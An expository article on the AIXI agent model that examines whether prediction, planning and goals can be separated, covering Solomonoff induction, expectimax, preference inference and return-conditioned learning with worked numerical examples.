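# Separating prediction from planning in AIXI and other idealized agents

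## AIXI: a universal predictor joined to an exhaustive planner

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. The agent starts with no information about its environment, learns from experience, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can calculate AIXI's choices exactly, so nobody can run it. Researchers use it to define the best possible behaviour given unlimited computation, and as a standard of comparison for agents that people can build.

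AIXI combines a predictor, which assigns probabilities to what the agent will observe, with a planner, which compares possible courses of action by their predicted results and selects one. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, took the planner from sequential decision theory, the standard mathematics of choosing a series of actions under uncertainty. That theory gives the best actions for an agent that knows the probabilities governing its environment. To handle unknown probabilities, Hutter added a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The name AIXI joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the predictor.

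### Agent, environment and value

In each cycle, the agent sends an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward, usually a number between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for every history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the latest action.

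Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the arrangement with a guessing game. In each cycle, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. The reward is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. With biased coins, another guess may be better, and the agent has to learn this from the tosses it has seen. The framework also allows more complex environments, where the next percept may depend on anything in the history, however far back, whereas much of the theory of learning agents assumes that some current state contains everything relevant.

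A goal is whatever the planner uses to rank outcomes, which in AIXI is reward. Legg and Hutter preferred a reward signal to a goal written into the agent because a built-in goal would restrict each agent to one task, and explaining a new goal in words would require the agent to understand language. In a narrow sense, the agent's goal is always to collect reward, but in a broad sense it varies because the environment determines what earns reward.

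An agent also needs a way to trade early rewards against late ones. One option is a horizon, a fixed number of cycles over which it adds rewards up. Another is discounting, which multiplies a reward $k$ cycles away by $\gamma^k$, for some number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, Legg and Hutter calculate, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it lies ten cycles ahead and for little more than 0.004 if it lies a hundred ahead, so the agent in effect looks about 20 cycles into the future. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the discounted return from cycle $t$ on as

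$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

where the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the total between 0 and 1. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, written $V^\pi_\nu$, is the return that the policy can expect there from a given history on.

### Solomonoff induction

Infinitely many rules fit any finite record. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, but the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$, an example from Legg and Hutter, gives the same four numbers and then 58. People choose 10 because its rule is simpler, a preference known as Occam's razor. Solomonoff made this preference exact by measuring simplicity by the length of a computer program.

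Take a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealized computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. A particular program $p$, which is $\ell(p)$ bits long, comes up with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$. Every additional bit halves the weight. Solomonoff's prior probability for a string $x$ is the chance that the machine's output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

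The sum runs over all programs whose output starts with $x$, and the asterisk stands for whatever follows. The predicted probability that the next symbol is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$. Programs whose output conflicts with the data drop out of the sum, and the rest keep their relative weights. Suppose only two programs remain, one of 10 bits that continues with 1 and one of 13 bits that continues with 0. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, so the predicted probability of a 1 is 8/9.

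Hutter's 2003 article bounds the predictor's total error on any sequence that a program can generate. The error at each step is the square of the difference between 1 and the probability given to the correct next symbol. Over the whole infinite sequence, these errors add up to at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K$, where $K$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence, the length of the shortest program that generates it. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most 347. Because the sum is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero, so the probability given to the correct symbol approaches 1. Solomonoff proved a similar result for random sequences, requiring only that some program computes their probabilities. The bound limits the total error but not when errors occur, so a large error may still come late.

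### The universal mixture

The same prior has a second form, which averages over hypotheses that assign probabilities, each weighted by $2^{-K}$ for its own complexity. For sequence prediction the two forms agree up to a constant factor, as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes. An agent needs hypotheses about environments, which take actions as inputs and return percepts. Averaging over them gives the universal mixture:

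$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

Here $e_{1:t}$ stands for the percepts up to cycle $t$, $a_{1:t}$ for the actions, $\nu$ for a candidate environment and $w(\nu)$ for its prior weight, which in AIXI is $2^{-K(\nu)}$. The double bar separates the percepts, which the mixture predicts, from the actions, which it takes as given, without assigning them probabilities.

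Learning is Bayes' rule applied to the weights. After $t$ cycles the weight of an environment is

$$w_t(\nu) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}.$$

An environment gains weight if it gave the actual percepts a higher probability than the average across the mixture, and its weight falls to zero if it ruled them out. The updated mixture is also an environment in the sense defined above, so a planner can use it to predict the results of actions that the agent has never taken. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), therefore calls it AIXI's "world model".

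### The AIXI equation

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts the whole agent in one line. With percepts written as $e$ and the agent's last cycle as $m$, the action in cycle $t$ is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\dots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,[r_t+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum includes every program $q$ that, given the actions, outputs exactly the specified percepts. These include the percepts already received, so a program that conflicts with the history contributes nothing. The bracket adds up the rewards in that possible future. The alternating sums and maxima, together called expectimax, then work back from the last cycle to the present. Each sum averages over percepts, which the agent cannot choose, and each maximum takes the best action at that point.

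| Symbols | Part | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| $\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}$ | Predictor | The weight of each possible future, given the past |
| $[r_t+\dots+r_m]$ | Goal | The score of each possible future |
| $\sum_{e_t}\dots\sum_{e_m}$ | Planner | An average over percepts, using the predictor's weights |
| $\max_{a_{t+1}}\dots\max_{a_m}$ | Planner | The best later action for each history that might arise |
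| $\arg\max_{a_t}$ | Planner | The action to take now |

The formula sums only over deterministic programs, but it also covers noisy environments because, as Hutter points out, a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. The weights are not normalized, but dividing them by the probability of the past would scale every option's value equally and leave the choice unchanged. In Kim and Lee's shorter notation, AIXI is $\pi^*_\xi$, the optimal policy in the environment $\xi$.

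### An example with two worlds

A case with two worlds shows why the order of the sums and maxima matters. An agent can take a safe action, which always yields a reward of 0.5, or a risky action, which always yields 0 in world A and 1 in world B. The agent assigns prior probability 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Two steps are left, and rewards are added without discounting.

A chooser that looks one step ahead compares 0.5 for the safe action with 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 for the risky one, so it plays safe. The agent learns nothing from the reward of 0.5, which was certain in both worlds, so B stays at 0.4 and the chooser plays safe again, collecting 1.0 in total.

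Expectimax evaluates the risky action by taking into account what the agent would do afterwards. With probability 0.4 the reward is 1, Bayes' rule raises the probability of B to 1, and the agent repeats the risky action for a total of 2. With probability 0.6 the reward is 0, the probability of B falls to 0, and the agent switches to the safe action for a total of 0.5. The expected total is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. Starting with the safe action is worth at most 1.0, so expectimax chooses the risky action.

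The gain comes entirely from being able to react to the first percept. If the agent had to fix both actions in advance, risky–risky would be worth 0.8 and risky–safe 0.9, so playing safe twice would be better. In the equation, the second maximum is inside the first sum, so the agent may choose a different second action for each possible first percept. Trying the risky action first becomes more attractive as the number of remaining steps grows. With $n$ steps left, it beats playing safe throughout whenever B's prior exceeds $1/(n+1)$, which is one half for a single step, one third for two steps and one tenth for nine.

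Both choosers use the same predictor, with the same 0.4, but they behave differently because one plans further ahead. Expectimax also doesn't need a separate bonus for curiosity. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) explains that an agent that plans with a mixture gathers information when it expects the information to raise later reward, and not otherwise.

### Legg–Hutter intelligence

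AIXI also serves as the top of a scale. Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a number for any policy $\pi$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^\pi_\mu.$$

The sum runs over all computable environments $\mu$ in which total reward cannot exceed 1, a restriction that makes discounting unnecessary. Simpler environments have more weight. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and the machine can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has led to reward after which observation scores higher. A learner that looks two rewards ahead scores higher again, because some environments give no reward for a first step that leads to a large reward at the second.

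No policy scores higher than AIXI on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure. This is largely a result of how the measure was built. Its weights are the prior weights of AIXI's own predictor, and Legg and Hutter say they derived it from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. AIXI's score is also an average across environments, so another policy can do better in a particular one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that with a badly chosen universal prior, AIXI may never come to act optimally. The measure is still useful here because it scores only behaviour, so it also applies to agents with no identifiable predictor or planner.

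### A program with the same two parts

AIXI is incomputable because of its predictor. No general procedure can determine which programs will eventually produce a given output, so no program can compute the last sum exactly. A program can only approach the correct value in the limit, with no general way to confirm that it has reached it. The planner adds the more ordinary difficulty that a full expectimax search grows exponentially with the horizon, since each step multiplies the number of possible histories by the number of actions times the number of percepts.

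Between 2009 and 2011, Veness, Ng, Hutter and two colleagues developed MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that a computer could run. It is dated but instructive, because they replaced AIXI's predictor and planner separately.

The predictor is context tree weighting, a method from data compression. It encodes percepts as strings of bits and predicts one bit at a time. Each hypothesis is a tree that sorts histories by their most recent bits, and each leaf estimates the probability that the next bit is 1. If $a$ zeros and $b$ ones have followed a leaf's context, the estimate is $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$, so one zero and three ones give 0.7. The method averages over all such trees up to a set depth $D$ and gives smaller trees more weight, which preserves Solomonoff's preference for simplicity within a far narrower class of hypotheses. Computing this average naively would take time on the order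 of $2^{2^D}$, but context tree weighting does it in time proportional to $D$. The trees use actions as context but do not learn to predict them.

"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" uses Monte Carlo tree search as its planner, a technique that had recently succeeded in computer Go. It samples possible futures from the predictor instead of listing them all. The paper's version of tic-tac-toe has 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations, so a full search would branch at least 177,147 ways at each step. The sampling search mostly explores branches that have looked good so far, but sometimes returns to the others. As the number of samples grows, its estimates converge on the expectimax values.

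One of the test problems, Tiger, has the same structure as the two-world example. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. Opening the gold door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1 and reports the tiger's position correctly with probability 0.85. Opening a door after a single report has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, while after two agreeing reports it is about 6.7. A good agent must therefore listen at least twice before opening a door. Hutter reports that the same program learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without receiving the rules. Veness and colleagues could use only a short search horizon, which misses information that becomes useful later, so as a compromise they occasionally forced the agent to explore.

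The search procedure accepts any environment model. In this program, at least, the predictor and the planner are separate pieces of software.

### Model-based and model-free learning

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, draws a related distinction between model-based and model-free methods. A model-based agent, such as AIXI or MC-AIXI-CTW, learns how its environment responds to actions and uses that model to choose what to do. A model-free agent learns a policy or a table of action-values directly from experience, where an action-value is the return to expect after taking a given action in a given situation. Legg and Hutter's crude table-keeper is model-free because it records what followed each action and can choose without predicting observations. Kim and Lee note that model-free methods dominate practical reinforcement learning, but that the agents proved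 optimal across general environments were all model-based until their own paper described a model-free one.

### Three conclusions from the split

AIXI's equation separates prediction from planning so cleanly that it is easy to generalize from it to other intelligent systems. Genewein and colleagues, reviewing the theory in 2026, write that the predictor could in principle do most of AIXI's difficult work, and that following the AIXI recipe would then mean adding explicit planning to an increasingly universal predictor. They consider it an open question how well present systems fit that description.

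One conclusion is that AIXI's generality comes from its predictor alone. Expectimax existed before AIXI and works for any environment whose probabilities the agent knows. Hutter added ξ, which lets the agent cope with an environment it does not know.

A planner also seems to be optional in the design of a general system, because the definition of the predictor ξ includes no maximization over actions. Without the planner, the system still answers questions about the future but takes no action.

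The remaining conclusion is that any goal can be combined with a fixed model of the world. The rewards are in their own bracket in the equation, so a different score could apparently replace them without changing any other symbol.

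## What it means for prediction, planning and goals to be separate

AIXI's equation has separate terms for the predictor, the planner and the goal. Whether other systems divide in the same way depends on which of three easily confused meanings of "divide" we use.

A system is separable in description if its behaviour matches what some predictor, planner and goal would jointly produce. It is separable in construction if it contains these as parts. It is separable in removal if an engineer can remove or replace one part and the others work as before.

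### Description without construction

The agent in the two-world example has two steps left and assigns a probability of 0.4 to world B, where the risky action succeeds. It can face only four histories when it chooses, so a short table can list its whole policy.

| History so far | Action |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Risky |
| Risky action, reward 1 | Risky |
| Risky action, reward 0 | Safe |
| Safe action, reward 0.5 | Safe |

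A programmer could store these four lines in a device without the probabilities, the rewards or the search. The device would still do exactly what expectimax does when it assigns B a probability of 0.4. A description in terms of predictor, planner and goal would be correct, although the device contains none of them.

The description is not unique either. Expectimax produces the same table for any probability of B between one third and one half. It also produces that table for an agent that gives B a probability of 0.6 but values the safe action at 0.7 instead of 0.5. For this agent, taking the risky action first is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 1.48, against 1.4 for playing safe twice. The higher probability of B and the higher value of the safe action cancel out, so an observer can't tell the two agents apart from their choices in this problem. AIXI allows even more freedom, since any policy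 can be an AIXI policy under some prior.

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) distinguishes state descriptions from process descriptions. A state description gives a criterion for recognizing something, such as defining a circle as the set of points at an equal distance from a centre. A process description explains how to make it, such as by holding one arm of a compass still and rotating the other. Here, expectimax gives a criterion for the right four entries in the table, but the device does not run expectimax to produce them.

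Such descriptions can still be useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and machine-learning researchers infer people's preferences and beliefs from their choices, on the assumption that those choices maximize expected reward. In one example, economists estimated the preferences of car buyers in Denmark, which has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and used the estimates to predict the effects of a lower tax. They did not need to find an equation inside a buyer's head, but they had to assume that preferences would stay the same when the tax changed, which a good fit to past purchases cannot guarantee.

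### Construction without removal

A system can also contain a real predictor and a real planner that work only with each other. Suppose two modules run the two-world agent. The forecasting module has a flaw and reports 0.6 for world B when the correct probability is 0.4. The planning module, tuned alongside it, subtracts 0.2 from any report other than 0 or 1 before it searches, so together they choose correctly. Replacing the flawed forecaster with an accurate one makes the agent worse. The planner now turns the correct 0.4 into 0.2 and values the risky opening at 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. It therefore plays safe twice for a total of 1.0, whereas the old pair would have chosen the risky opening, which has an expected total of 1.1.

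In his account of nearly decomposable systems, Simon treated this kind of dependence as a matter of degree. He pictured a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out in hours, while the rooms take days. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. The rate of heat flow between two cubicles is large only if they share a room, and otherwise stays below some small number ε. Fewer systems count as nearly decomposable if an analyst requires a smaller ε.

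*Complex systems* (2011), a commentary on Simon, connects this property with modularity, meaning that a subsystem works roughly the same way whatever changes in the others. The tuned pair of modules is not modular in this sense because the planner depends on the forecaster's particular error. AIXI is more modular within a single decision, since its planner queries the mixture without altering it. Over several decisions, the planner and predictor affect each other strongly. In the two-world example, the predictor learns which world the agent is in only if the planner tries the risky action. Replacing the planner therefore changes what the predictor learns, even though its learning rule stays the same.

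Simon thought that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable but that many natural ones are, and he explained why with a story about two watchmakers. Each builds watches of about 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever he stops to answer the phone. Hora makes stable units of ten parts and joins ten of these into a larger unit, so an interruption undoes only the unit he is working on. Tempus has no stable units and must start the watch again. If there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Complex things that arise step by step should therefore tend to consist of stable units.

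Simon's watchmaker parable supports the claim that parts can be built separately more than the claim that they can be removed from a working whole. Hora's units hold together on their own, but a finished watch doesn't keep time with one of them missing. Simon also left open whether the world looks hierarchical partly because people fail to notice or understand things that aren't.

### One policy, many planners and rewards

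In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017, published at NeurIPS 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether an observer who knows the environment and a person's policy could work out the person's goals. The policy fully describes the person's behaviour, so watching the person further would add nothing.

A planner here is a function $p$ that turns a reward function $R$ into a policy $\pi$. This is broader than AIXI's planner because it includes a person's beliefs, biases and mistakes. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. If a rational planner with reward $R$ is compatible with the policy, two very different pairs are too.

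| Planner | Reward | How the pair produces the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | $R$ | It picks the actions that are best under $R$ |
| Perverse | $-R$ | It picks the actions that are worst under $-R$, which are the best under $R$ |
| Indifferent | Any, including 0 | It outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward |

The indifferent planner is enough to prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. Another uninformative solution looks rational because its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, but its reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

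Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Some are harmless, such as doubling every reward, which changes no choice. Others disappear if the observer can watch a rational agent in enough different environments. If the agent's rationality is unknown, more environments need not help, because perverse and indifferent planners can reproduce its behaviour in all of them. As a result, whatever someone does to help the person, some compatible reward function makes the helper's regret, the shortfall from the best achievable value, at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

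All three pairs predict the same behaviour for the person's current goal, but they make different predictions for a new one. Given a new reward function, the rational planner would maximize it, the perverse planner would minimize it, and the indifferent planner would behave as before. So even if a description fits the behaviour perfectly, an engineer can't rely on it to predict the effect of replacing the goal.

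### Why simplicity does not single out the intended pair

Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity and found that Solomonoff induction's preference for shorter programs is not enough here.

A short program can compute the policy from any compatible pair by applying $p$ to $R$, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The indifferent pair consists of the policy plus a short instruction to ignore the reward, so it is close to the simplest a compatible pair can be.

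The perverse pair differs from the intended one by two minus signs, so their complexities differ by at most a small constant. If that constant is 10 bits, a prior of $2^{-\ell}$ could give one pair about 1,000 times the weight of the other. Which pair gets more weight may depend on quirks of the programming language. No later observation can correct a wrong choice, because the two pairs always make identical predictions.

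The result requires a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as negation have short programs. Someone could design a language that gives the intended pair a one-symbol name, but they would already have to know that pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is more complex than the indifferent one. A realistic account of a person has to state how far each choice departs from what the person wants. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number shifts the price that people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake vary between cultures and individuals, and a person may change their mind after hearing an argument. Choosing one set of judgements adds information that the policy does not contain.

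### What assumptions and mechanisms add

People nevertheless infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree about what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions that they could not have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

Machine learning research commonly assumes that people choose rationally apart from random noise. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, show the limits of this assumption with a student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work, or may have overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming noisy rationality gives no way to decide between these explanations, which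 differ in both what the student predicted and what the student wanted. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) includes both predictions and goals among the factors an observer must infer. It lists mistaken beliefs about the environment alongside utilities and discount factors, and makes the inference depend on normative specifications.

Shah and colleagues tried weaker assumptions on simulated agents that moved around a grid and had various biases. Assuming that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks was not enough, since a planner that minimizes $-R$ in every task still fits. They therefore added either an assumption that the agent is close to optimal or a set of tasks with known rewards. Learning the planner from data could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network they used as the planner was only approximate, and its inaccuracy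 outweighed the benefit of learning. Even a correct account of how reward leads to behaviour would leave some doubt about the reward, because several reward functions typically remain compatible with one policy, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Knowing an agent's mechanism also provides evidence about its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and deciding whether to call or fold. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win, and in this hand the two goals are exact opposites. One program for Alice estimates from the cards that she will probably win, and calls. Another estimates from Bob's confident play that she will probably lose, and also calls. Reading the code reveals which goal she has, provided that a variable named "probability of winning"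 really represents that probability.

Armstrong's later post *Learning human preferences* considers code without such names. Even someone who can see every module and connection may be able to swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the diagram. Further assumptions narrow the possible labelings, for instance that preferences change more slowly than beliefs as observations come in.

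A commenter on the post objected that a preference for simplicity should favour modules, because they make programs shorter. The commenter gave the example of a hockey game in which the teams switch sides for the second period. An account that states each team's aim separately can describe the switch much more easily than one that lists moves.

The objection is reasonable as a point about how agents are built, since the shortest program for a versatile agent may well contain a goal and a search. But an observer can treat that whole program as an indifferent planner, or reverse the signs of both planner and reward, and the description barely gets longer. Looking for the simplest description may therefore reveal the parts without settling which of them is the goal. Experiments on the parts can go further. If changing one module redirects the agent's efforts but leaves its forecasts unchanged,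 that module works as a goal, whatever its label.

### Which sense each conclusion requires

We can conclude that generality lies in the predictor alone only if the system is actually built from separate parts. Being able to describe it that way is not enough, because an observer can choose a description that credits whichever part they like, for example by assigning the whole policy to an indifferent planner. The system must contain an identifiable predictor, and that predictor must account for the range of problems the system can handle.

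A planner is optional only if it meets the condition of separation in removal, which means that the predictor must work as well without it. A designer who adds a planner needs a predictor that can predict the results of actions nobody has taken, in a form the planner can use.

The conclusion that any goal can be combined with a fixed world model also requires separation in removal, here applied to the goal. The predictor must stay accurate in the situations the new goal leads to, and the planner must pursue that goal as competently as it pursued the old one.

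## Predicting what happens and predicting what an action would cause

To compare actions, a planner needs predictions of what would happen if the agent took actions it has not taken and may never take. Solomonoff's predictor was not designed to supply these, since it treats every symbol in a stream as something to predict. AIXI's mixture ξ takes the actions as given. This difference determines what each predictor learns from the agent's own behaviour.

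### Two kinds of universal predictor

If we write an agent's history as a single stream, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$, and give it to Solomonoff's predictor, the predictor assigns a probability to the next action as well as to the next percept. If the agent has pressed the same button a hundred times, the predictor will assign a high probability to the agent pressing it again.

Each hypothesis in ξ is instead a chronological conditional semimeasure, written $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$. It is conditional because it gives a separate distribution over percepts for each sequence of actions. It is chronological because a percept may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones. It is a semimeasure because its probabilities may add up to less than 1, since a program can run forever without producing the next percept. For every possible next action $a_{t+1}$,

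$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \;\ge\; \sum_{e_{t+1}}\nu(e_{1:t+1}\,\|\,a_{1:t+1}).$$

The sum runs over percepts, not actions. If an agent has two actions and the environment always returns a percept, the values of $\nu$ for all one-cycle histories add up to 2, or 1 for each action. The environment therefore gives a probability distribution over histories only when combined with a policy, which supplies the probabilities of the actions.

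Converting a single hypothesis from one format to the other is easy, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Adding any rule for actions, such as choosing them uniformly at random, turns an environment into a distribution over the whole stream of actions and percepts. Taking the probability of each percept given the history and the latest action converts that distribution back into an environment.

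Mixtures of many hypotheses are harder to convert because the two kinds update their weights differently. In ξ, a hypothesis's weight changes only according to how well it predicts percepts. In a mixture over whole streams, a hypothesis also gains weight if it predicted the agent's last action well, and its predictions about percepts then count for more.

### When an action becomes false evidence

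*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple game to show how this can go wrong. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box containing it. A sequence model trained on records of the expert learns to predict a prize after either box is opened, which is correct when the expert is choosing.

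The model could instead choose a box by sampling from its own predictions. It has no information about the prize, so it picks each box with probability 1/2. If it then treats its choice like the expert's, it infers that the prize is in the chosen box and predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

The model conditioned on its action when it should have intervened. Conditioning on an action restricts attention to the cases in which that action occurred, together with whatever usually causes it. Intervening sets the action from outside and removes its link to those causes. In the notation of causal inference, $do(a)$ marks an action set in this way. If θ is a hidden fact, such as the location of the prize, the two ways of updating on an action $a$ and an observation $o$ are

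$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),$$
$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ appears only in the first line. Including it counts the action as evidence about θ, which is right if and only if whoever acted knew θ. Ortega and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning normally avoids the error by treating an action as a label that selects a distribution over observations, rather than as a random variable. AIXI's mixture does the same, so its weight update has the form of the second line.

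In a repeated game, self-delusion can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. Suppose a model imitating the expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. Losing is three times as likely on any other arm as on the best one, so the odds that arm 3 is the best should fall to a third of their previous value. But a model that conditions on its own action also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert pulls arm 3 six times as often when it is the best. The odds therefore double, and the probability that arm 3 is the best rises from 1/5 to 1/3 when it should fall to 1/13.

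Ortega and colleagues report three runs of 20 rounds for each method. With conditioning, the agent settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, and in one of these it pulled the same bad arm 19 times. With intervention, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs. Six runs are too few to measure how often the error occurs, but the calculation shows why losing does not correct it.

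The same problem can affect a language model, for which its own words are actions and the user's words are observations. If the model guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, then reads that sentence as if it came from someone who had seen the menu, it will treat its own guess as evidence about the menu. The effect is small if the conversation already reveals what the model needs to know. Conditioning on actions is also harmless if no hidden fact influences both the actions and the observations. In the box game, a model that could see the prize before choosing would make the same predictions by either method.

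Knowing when to intervene requires causal knowledge that accurate prediction alone may not provide. Suppose someone secretly places the prize in whichever box the player opens. The records would look exactly like the informed expert's, with a prize in every opened box, but here opening a box at random would produce a prize. A sequence predictor could predict both sets of records perfectly without distinguishing the two cases.

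### Choosing actions by predicting success

The old idea of planning as inference treats success as if it had already been observed and infers which actions led to it. Some reinforcement-learning systems, including the Decision Transformer of 2021, apply a simple version. Engineers train a sequence model on records of actions and the returns that followed, then use it to predict the next action given that the return will be high. If this worked in general, an agent with a good predictor would need no separate planner.

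An agent can choose between a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and loses 10 otherwise, and a sure option that pays 5. The gamble has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. In a record of 1,000 plays of each option, about 100 of the gambles returned 10 and none of the sure plays did. Given a return of 10, an accurate predictor therefore assigns probability 1 to the action having been the gamble. The roughly 900 losses don't affect this prediction, because conditioning on a return of 10 excludes them, and more data would only confirm it.

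Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the policy that such a system learns from unlimited data:

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g\mid s)}.$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $g$ is the target return and $\beta$ is the policy that produced the records. The formula favours actions that often led to the target, but also actions that were common in the records.

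Asking for a return of exactly 5 would select the sure option, but the designer would have to know that 5 is the right target. Asking for at least 5 matches 100 winning gambles and 1,000 sure plays in the records, so the system gambles one time in 11. If the records had contained 10,000 gambles, it would gamble half the time and lose 1.5 per play on average, even though neither option had become better or worse.

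Sometimes no choice of target return leads conditioning to pick the best action. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, every return is either 0 or 1. If one action succeeds with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the recorded policy took the better action only a tenth of the time, then each action accounts for half of the successes. Conditioning on success therefore chooses each action with equal probability, which gives an expected return of 0.5, compared with 0.9 for a planner.

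In these examples, the predictor already contains the information a planner needs. A planner would use the predicted distribution of returns after each action to calculate that action's average return, then choose the action with the highest average. Return conditioning instead finds which action is likely given a particular return, so it treats good luck as something the agent can choose.

### When conditioning works

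Conditioning on success can find the best policy if luck plays no part. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that it does so in a deterministic environment if the records include the best achievable return and the designer uses that return as the target. They also bound the error when the environment is nearly deterministic. Suppose that each step deviates from its usual result with probability at most ε, that the target return appears in at least a fraction α of the records from every starting point, and that the system reduces the target by each reward it receives. Over $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the achieved return then falls short of the target by at most

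$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

With ten steps, a target found in a tenth of the records, and a deviation probability of one in a thousand, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If the deviation probability is one in a hundred, the bound is 12, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall cannot exceed 10.

The need for records of success also limits the method. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic environment in which the system needs about $10^{H/2}$ records to learn the better action, because the recorded policy almost never completes a good run. In general, the method cannot combine the good beginning of one run with the good ending of another. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step as expectimax does, can combine them because it needs examples only of the individual steps.

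According to *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022), a system of this kind can reliably reach a target only if knowing that a run reached it does not change the probabilities of how the environment responded along the way. A return of 10 fails this test in the gambling example, because knowing the return raises the probability of a win from 0.1 to 1. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) points out that replacing the return with a learned summary of the future does not solve the problem if the summary still contains information about luck.

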